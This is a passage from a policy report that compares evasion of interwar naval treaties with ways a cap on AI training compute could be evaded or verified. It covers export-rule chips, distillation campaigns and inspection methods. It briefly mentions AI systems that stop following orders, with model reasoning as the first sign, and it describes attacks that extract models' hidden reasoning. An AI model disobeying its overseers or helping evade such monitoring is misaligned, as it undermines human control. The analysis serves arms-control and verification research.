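- 46,850 tons and 8.40 metres
- 45,000 tons and 8.15 metres
- 43,000 tons and 7.85 metres

Weight added during construction cannot explain false figures chosen in advance. A German memo advised against declaring higher figures than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

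Some of the false declarations gained Germany surprisingly little. The Scharnhorst and Gneisenau actually weighed 31,300 tons each, well within the 35,000-ton limit that applied when Germany reported them. The 1935 agreement allowed Germany 183,750 tons of capital ships, and its seven ships totaled about 180,000 tons at their true weights. Their declared weights totaled only 152,000 tons, which left room on paper for most of another battleship.

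The Bismarck and its sister ship Tirpitz exceeded the limit on size. Raeder's lawyer argued that the problem disappeared in June 1938, when the limit rose to 45,000 tons before either ship was finished. But the new limit did not correct the false report, and Britain had spent two years planning against smaller ships than Germany was building.

The Bismarck's 15-inch guns were a gamble too. International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *Battleship Bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021) notes that the 1936 treaty limited new battleships to 14-inch guns. But the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan had not accepted it, so the guns became legal.

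### Lawful ships at the limit

Many navies built as close to the limits as they could without lying. The Washington treaty's maximum for a cruiser, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, soon became the standard size. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. According to Hoffman, by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, while the United States had 155,000.

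A cruiser that really weighed the 10,000 tons allowed by treaty was compliant, even if the other side disliked it. An AI chip designed to fall just below an export limit is compliant in the same way.

Other cases depended on how governments read the rules. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were each 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships, which Hoffman counts as bending the treaty. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons per ship for protection against air and submarine attack. That clause was about reconstructing "retained" ships, and applying it to two carriers still being built is a stretch.

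Britain also protested at how the United States modernised its old battleships. The treaty barred most changes to the "general type of mounting" of the main guns, and the two governments disagreed over whether this stopped a navy from raising its guns to fire farther. British designers also interpreted the treaty to their own advantage, reportedly leaving the water in anti-torpedo compartments out of a battleship's standard displacement.

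These disputes differ from the German and Italian cases because the other side could know the facts and argue about them. A treaty can settle such arguments with a better definition or a committee to interpret it. Neither would have helped Britain with the Bismarck, because Germany declared a false tonnage under a clear definition.

### Ships built for conversion

Japan also prepared for the end of the limits. In the 1930s it built several tenders, support ships for submarines or seaplanes, designed to be easily converted into aircraft carriers. It converted five between 1940 and 1944: Takasaki, Tsurugizaki, Taigei, Chitose and Chiyoda.

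Japan had a good reason to want such a reserve, because by Hoffman's count its carriers came to 79,000 tons in 1936, against an allowance of 81,000. Tenders did not count towards that total. The Washington treaty banned most peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, but had no similar rule for naval support ships.

The ships also did not fit the definition of a carrier. The 1930 treaty, in the text published by NavWeaps, defined a carrier as a ship designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. A working submarine tender had another purpose, even if its designers planned to convert it later. Japan was no longer bound by any limit when it converted the ships, so the scheme was probably legal throughout.

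The 1936 treaty tried to deal with this problem by requiring governments to list their support ships, say what each was for, and give four months' notice before converting one into a warship. A ship could not count as a support ship if it was armoured, was faster than 28 knots or had more than two aircraft catapults. Those rules might have exposed a suspicious tender, but Japan did not sign the treaty.

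Japan used a different gap for an earlier ship, the carrier Ryujo. The Washington treaty counted a carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryujo to be smaller. While the ship was still under construction, the 1930 treaty closed the gap by covering carriers of any displacement.

Japan gave false figures for the Mogami-class cruisers and later converted them. It first armed them with 6.1-inch guns, which made them light cruisers under the 1930 treaty. After the limits lapsed, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones, and the American sheet of 1942 lists ten on each ship.

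### The Yamato

The giant Japanese battleship Yamato did not break the naval treaties, although people often cite it as the worst violation. Japan began designing it in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave, but the treaties did not restrict design work. It laid the keel in 1937, after its treaty limits had ended.

Hoffman gives the Yamato's displacement as 72,000 tons, twice the old limit, but that is its loaded weight. Its standard displacement was nearer 63,000 tons. Japan hid the construction behind screens and officially described the 18.1-inch guns as 16-inch. Maurer and Maurer's *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023) likewise describes an attempt to hide battleship construction in the late 1930s.

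The secrecy was lawful because Japan no longer had to report anything, but it forced the other powers to decide how large to build their own ships without knowing what Japan was building. The case is better evidence of what can happen when a treaty ends than of cheating under it. Two years' notice gave Japan time to have a design ready.

### Overloaded ships in bad weather

Japanese designers tried to fit too much into small hulls, with fatal results. The 1930 treaty did not count surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats below that size and armed them heavily. In the early hours of 12 March 1934, one of them, the Tomozuru, left Sasebo for a training exercise in rough seas. Waves coming from behind at an angle matched the boat's natural roll, and it capsized, killing about 100 men.

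Investigators found that the weapons had put the centre of gravity too high. They blamed the officers who had demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who had agreed to fit them.

The Ryujo had a similar problem. During construction, the navy doubled its planned number of aircraft to 48, and the designers added a second hangar above the first. Because the ship was top-heavy, it was back in the yard within a year of completion, according to Old Tokyo's *I.J.N. light aircraft carrier Ryujo, c. 1935*.

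A worse accident followed in September 1935, when the Japanese Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during exercises. The waves tore the bows off two destroyers and damaged many other ships, and 54 men died. This time the main fault was weak hulls, which designers had made as light as they could. A commission under Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura investigated, and the navy strengthened its ships.

The repairs added weight, so ships that were already too heavy moved further from their declared figures. The accidents also suggest a limit on this kind of evasion. A navy can declare any weight it likes, but if it tries to get closer to that figure by making the ship lighter, the ship may not be safe at sea.

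### How far the treaties restrained battleship building

The treaties still limited capital ships despite cheating on weight. Britain, Japan and the United States scrapped or cancelled 66 of them under the Washington treaty, as Maurer and Maurer record. Japan completed no new battleships during the building holiday, which the 1930 treaty extended to the end of 1936. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that Japan spent money on rebuilding its old battleships because it could not replace them.

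Farley points out that battleships were easy to define and hard to hide. A navy could add a few thousand tons to a ship without much risk, but it could not keep an extra battleship secret for the years it took to build. The treaties worked best for limits that outsiders could check by counting ships.

Costlow doubts that the treaties caused much restraint, since the governments had already decided to save money. Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, admitted that his country could not afford the fleet it had planned. The US Congress was so reluctant to spend that from 1923 to 1932 it authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

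Money was clearly a large part of why navies held off building battleships, but they still wanted them. Hoffman notes that from 1934, as the end of the limits approached, the US Navy regularly asked for more battleships than carriers, at one point seven to one. Britain laid down the King George V on 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday ended, which suggests that the ban had been holding Britain back.

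The extra weight also seems to have given little advantage to the navies that cheated. Hoffman found no sign that it decided any battle in the Second World War. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on the size of its ships.

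## Capability gains that a limit on computing power does not count

Training compute, like a warship's tonnage, is an indirect measure of what governments worry about. A developer could comply with a limit on compute and still produce a more capable model each year, much as navies fitted all the fighting power they could into a 10,000-ton cruiser.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

Nvidia has designed several chips to fit just under American export limits. Under the first limits, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Fast links matter because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results.

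Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links on its A100 and H100 and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the US export rules made large clusters less efficient but did not limit the speed of the processors. The H100's processing performance is more than three times the export-control threshold, and the H800 kept nearly all of that performance.

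The Commerce Department concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800, or if its processing performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

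The density test stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. For example, a chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres is far below the performance threshold of 4,800, but the rule still covers it because its density is 6.7. Officials apparently chose the density threshold with the A100 in mind, since that chip has a density of 6.04, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023).

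By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later chip, the H20, according to the Institute for Progress paper *The H20 Problem*.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 rule, which had a lighter procedure for chips just below the main limits. For a chip of the H20's density, that procedure applied from a performance of 2,400, and the H20's was about 2,370. The H20 did arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed but had faster memory, which helps more with running a model than with training one. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and later approved them again.

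In January 2026 the department relaxed the rules by agreeing to consider licences for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Nvidia's H200 qualified without redesign. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips.

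The A800, H800 and H20 were all lawful when Nvidia sold them, like cruisers built exactly to the tonnage limit. The United States took a year to remedy this with a better definition. The January rule also requires an independent tester in the United States to check each product's performance before export, according to the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS. The naval treaties had no such safeguard.

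Chip designers can also lie, as the German navy did about the Bismarck. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, cannot easily tell from a design file how fast a chip will be, and CSET says they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. In one case, the Institute for Progress reports, the Chinese company Huawei violated the export rules by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips.

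### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This is called algorithmic progress, and it would weaken a fixed cap even if nobody cheated.

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A developer who stays within a cap of 10^24 FLOP can then build a model that would once have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of C allows models that would originally have taken C × r^t. To keep abilities where they were, governments would have to cut the cap to C ÷ r^t, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in this example.

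Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at this rate a developer could match the model within the cap after one year. The table applies other rates to two thresholds in the MIRI draft, the ban above 10^24 FLOP and the exemption from monitoring below 10^22 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
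|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2 years |

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a study from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found yearly savings of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but it had few examples and describes the method as quite unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a higher figure, which commenters disputed.

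The highest figures come from comparisons of this kind, in which a developer matches what others have already done. The developer can copy published methods and sometimes train on the older model's answers, so part of the saving may come from imitation. Savings from imitation would still matter under a treaty, because the older models would still exist.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the gains from better algorithms at about 3,360-fold, lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. Spread evenly over a decade, these come to about 2.3- and 2.7-fold a year. But the gains did not arrive evenly. At the scale of training common in 2023, 72 per cent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A government could therefore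 see little change for several years and then find that one discovery had made its cap on computing power far too high.

The same paper finds that the gains depend on the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP, a very small run, a decade of algorithmic progress may have cut the computing power needed by only a factor of 20. A cap might therefore slow algorithmic progress by preventing researchers from testing ideas in the largest runs, though a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow runs large enough to test many ideas.

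A threefold gain each year is a reasonable assumption for planning, but a treaty should not depend on it. The naval powers could leave their 35,000-ton limit on battleships unchanged from 1922 to 1938 because ship design improved slowly and fitting too much into a hull made a worse ship. A compute cap would need regular cuts to offset such gains, and each cut would need the agreement of governments whose companies wanted a higher cap. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds and would also restrict research into better algorithms.

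*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, contains the much-quoted finding that the price of using a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profit margins, so neither figure belongs in the table above. At 13-fold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would appear to be worth 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, which the price data do not support.

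### Open weights

If governments stopped all large training runs tomorrow, people would still have the models that developers had already published. Some of these took more computation to train than the MIRI draft would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download either one.

The best published models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Proposals to monitor clusters of sixteen H100s would not affect someone with one consumer card.

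Publishing a model is usually lawful and often useful, since it lets outside researchers study the model and helps small companies avoid depending on large ones. It would be a way to evade a treaty only if a party used it to pass on a capability that the treaty restricted.

A rule could still control what developers publish in future. It could require testing before publication, because nobody can recall a model afterwards. It could also cover companies that run published models for many customers and large projects that train those models further, though it could not reach the copies already on private computers.

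### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains a second model, the "student", to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected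 nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

By September the alleged numbers were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. 春夏冬's *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for other companies, including 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days. Moonshot also allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as its own and kept the exchanges for training.

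OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign in July 2026 that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, the working that a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI blocked more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for that link.

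The American government has made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

Their advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but it also says that R1 came out in early 2025, before either of those models existed. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The error is a reason to be cautious about how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model, though it does not disprove the broader accusation, which matches what the American developers say they saw. Those developers also have an interest in the answer, since they compete with the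 Chinese companies and Anthropic supports chip export controls.

No AI treaty makes distillation illegal. The alleged campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use, and any use of stolen credit cards to open accounts would be a crime.

A compute threshold would count the training of the student model but not the much larger computation that went into the original model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of data. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is well below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep unmonitored, would finish this training in about 20 days at half speed.

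Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips. This is probably right for developers who go beyond imitation and have the student model practise on tens of thousands of new tasks, which takes much more computation, but it is less convincing for those who only copy.

The companies that sell access to AI models are the obvious place to apply a rule. They can check customers' identities, watch for many accounts asking similar questions, and share their findings with other providers, since a campaign's requests may be spread across several of them. A treaty could make these checks compulsory. It could also require developers to declare which models' outputs they trained on, and count part of the original model's training compute towards the new model's total.

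Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. In OpenAI's tests, student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the company's claim that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an AI system has stopped following orders. A treaty that encouraged providers to hide reasoning would make distillation harder, but it would also worsen everyday supervision.

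None of these defences works for a model with open weights, because users can collect as many answers as they like on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them.

### More computation when a model runs

A training threshold covers only the computation used in training, but developers can also get better results by using more computation each time someone uses the model. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. A user can also run many copies of the model on one problem and keep the best result.

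The gains seem to be large. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Not all of the difference comes from extra computation when the models are used, because developers also train reasoning models differently.

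Counting operations is also a poor way to measure how much work a group of chips can do when running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on memory and the links between chips, which a total in FLOP leaves out, so an inspector who rated the H20 only by its arithmetic speed would underestimate it.

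Because prices fall 13-fold a year, the same budget buys more use of a model each year. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance initially falls at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that this rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

A treaty could limit heavy use through the chips, since anyone running thousands of copies of a large model needs a data centre. Inspectors there could check how many chips the operator had and whether it was training models or running them. But a cap on running models would affect every user, including hospitals and software companies, so governments would probably accept it only for a few dangerous uses. Those uses are harder to recognise from outside, because a chip may be doing much the same arithmetic whether the customer is designing a medicine or a weapon.

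### Experienced researchers

After a halt, thousands of people would also still know how to train large models. They would remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and much of this never appears in published papers.

The MIRI draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance using interviews and whistleblower reports, among other methods. They could also look at who was hiring AI researchers and whether a well-known team had suddenly stopped publishing. Governments could pay researchers to do permitted work, so that fewer would have a reason to join a secret project.

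However, Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. An inspector who interviews a researcher in detail about a new training method may learn the method and could take it back to their own country.

Germany's officers and submarine designers likewise kept their knowledge through the years of disarmament. AI researchers under a cap could practise more easily, because they could legally run small experiments at home. Some methods help only at large scale, so small experiments are an imperfect substitute for large ones, but a researcher would learn more from them than a German soldier learned from training with a wooden gun.

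Germany's experts also needed much time and industrial capacity before their knowledge became a military threat. The first submarines were built quickly only because workers had already collected the parts, and the air force needed about five years and a far larger aircraft industry. Other governments could see much of this happening and had time to respond.

A copied AI model leaves far less time to respond. Researchers who leave a laboratory with only their knowledge would still have to find chips and train a new model, but someone who takes the finished model can use it the same day. A small model may run on hardware that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. A government would still need data centres to run thousands of copies of a large model, and data centres are much easier to find than a copied file.

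## Which verification tools would have caught each evasion route

Someone who hides chips leaves different traces from someone who hides what the chips are doing, so an AI treaty would need several verification tools. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work that their operator reported?
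- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do work that the operator left out?
- Does anyone have a large undeclared cluster of chips?

A government that planned to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so a treaty would be only about as strong as that check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the weakest check to be the search for undeclared clusters, because buildings that house small clusters look much like ordinary ones.

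### Chip inventories from factory to data centre

An inventory of AI chips would start at the factory, where inspectors would record each chip's identity as it left. Every later owner would report when the chip arrived, moved, broke or went for scrap. Inspectors would compare these reports and check a random sample of chips in person. If a chip left a distributor but never reached a data centre, they would know which owner to question.

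Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

The Cold War offers a precedent for watching factories. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Only a handful of plants make and package the most advanced AI chips, so a similar arrangement would not need many people.

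Chips already in use are harder to account for. The Control Commission had a similar problem with Germany's wartime weapons, because it never received a reliable starting total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Much of the work would involve a few large owners, since five American companies held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

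Even a very good inventory could miss a lot of computing power. Suppose it covered 99 per cent of ten million H100-class chips, leaving 100,000 unaccounted for. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half the 8-bit speed given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing chips could therefore do the following:

- **In one second:** 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations
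- **In 116 days, or about ten million seconds:** 4 × 10^19 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 400 times the MIRI draft's limit for new training, and the chips would pass that limit in about seven hours. They would have roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

In the worst case, a single owner would hold all 100,000 missing chips. In practice, some would be broken and others would belong to many small owners. A single owner would also need about 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide in one place. But to keep the gap below 1,000 chips, the inventory would have to account for 99.99 per cent of the ten million, and public data are far less accurate than that.

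### Location checks and random returns

A chip can help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip was not in Shanghai, some 3,800 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

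*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software for location checks would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Someone who could interfere with the network, the servers or a chip's secret key might be able to falsify the result.

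These checks work only when a chip is running and connected, so they would not track servers in transit. They could still reveal a problem if thousands of servers that a buyer claimed to have installed never responded.

For chips in storage, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. An official would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy, where staff would examine and return them. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. Owners already remove chips for repair, and in one group of 1,056 chips about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year, so a few extra removals should be manageable.

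Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective but new. These ratings are their own judgement, because nobody has yet tried either method on a large scale against a determined smuggler.

### Routine inspections and the 59 servers

In a routine inspection, the operator sends a list of its chips with serial numbers, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will receive the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check the identities of those staff, choose machines at random and compare the serial numbers of the chips inside with the list. They should also switch the machines on, authenticate each chip using its secret key and look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

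*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Video inspections are cheaper. In one version, a staff member carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor decides where to go and what to open. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less reliable than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video.

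Switching servers on matters more than checking a large number of them. Suppose 5 per cent of the servers at a declared site are fakes that look real from the outside. Counting every server would find none of them. If inspectors switch on 59 servers chosen at random, the chance that all of them are real is 0.95^59, or about 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

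The proportion of fakes matters much more than the size of the site. While 59 tests work about as well for 200,000 servers as for 2,000, inspectors would need 299 tests for the same chance of finding a fake if 1 per cent of the servers were fakes, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent were. In the Supermicro case, where prosecutors allege that thousands of servers were replicas, a handful of tests would probably have been enough to find one.

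To hide the loss of 1,000 H100s, an operator would need 125 fake eight-chip servers. At a site with 100,000 servers, inspectors would have to test about 2,400 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. That is a lot of work, but it is possible if the servers are already running and can respond to tests electronically.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which servers the inspectors will choose, and it covers only declared servers.

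### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one party demand access at short notice to a place the other has not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, learned the importance of access to undeclared sites in Iraq. Its early inspections there concentrated on declared facilities, and it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country.

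The difficulty with challenge inspections is getting a government to request one. Germany's neighbours never used their right to a League of Nations investigation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator, and therefore propose that certain warning signs, such as unexplained computing activity, should trigger an inspection automatically.

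That would spare governments from making the first accusation. But the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign, and each would want a threshold that its own data centres would not cross by accident.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements out of 100. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. *Trust but Quantify* recommends deep access and automatic triggers, but its scores cannot show that these features catch more violations, because the authors chose to give both extra weight. The finding that two-party treaties have stronger verification is more useful, since it suggests the United States and China could agree on stricter checks with each other than a large group of countries would accept.

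Staffing would limit both kinds of inspection. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. By one estimate, the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. AI inspectors would also be expensive to keep. IAEA inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

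### Satellites and electricity records

To find data centres, satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips use about 10 megawatts but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. They need large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

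Smaller clusters are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A thousand H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test of software that finds data centres in satellite images, it found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that this was a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

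Electricity companies can look for hidden data centres by checking which customers have high, almost constant demand day and night. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. A hidden cluster using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Outsiders would also need the local electricity company's help, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

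These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if someone tried to conceal it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other tools.

### Workload verification

The hardest technical task is to check what declared chips have computed without exposing the operator's models or its customers' data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one approach:

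1. Devices called network taps copy the data going in and out of a group of servers.
2. Each tap turns the data into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal what the data contain. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
3. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to isolated computers inside the data centre.
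4. Those computers rerun the work and compare the result with the recorded one. They report whether it matches and whether the work followed the rules.

The operator has to keep its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. If it later changes a record, the new hash will not match the old one. If it lies about which model produced an answer, the rerun should give a different result.

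Random sampling makes this practical. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Even so, at a site with 200,000 H100s, 0.1 per cent of the work could occupy 200 chips. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could run more than sixteen without monitoring.

The two governments would also have to trust the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap whose results each side can check with its own processor, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The working draft applies the same principle to the isolated computers, and a result is released only if the computers agree.

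Exact reruns are difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The draft's author argues that operators can solve this for finished models by recording details such as the hardware, the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. Training is harder to rerun, as a commenter pointed out and the author partly accepted. False alarms are another problem, because if honest operators often fail the checks, a dishonest one can blame its failures on the equipment.

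Sampling records would also miss work that never appeared in them. Inspectors could catch this by adding up the computing time that the declared jobs needed and comparing it with the time the chips were running. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 500,000, the missing 220,000 would be enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, three times the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Power meters could help show whether the chips were idle, but they are imprecise, and at a site with 100,000 chips an error of 1 per cent could hide the work of 1,000 chips.

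A simpler method is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and slow links to everything else. Each group could still run models to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would check cables and switches instead of software, and existing equipment would need only small changes.

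AI chips could also record their own activity, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar security features on commercial chips. Some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the hardware, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, although inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) group the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and conclude that all three need more research and testing. They also want governments to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims.

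### Payments, owners and customers

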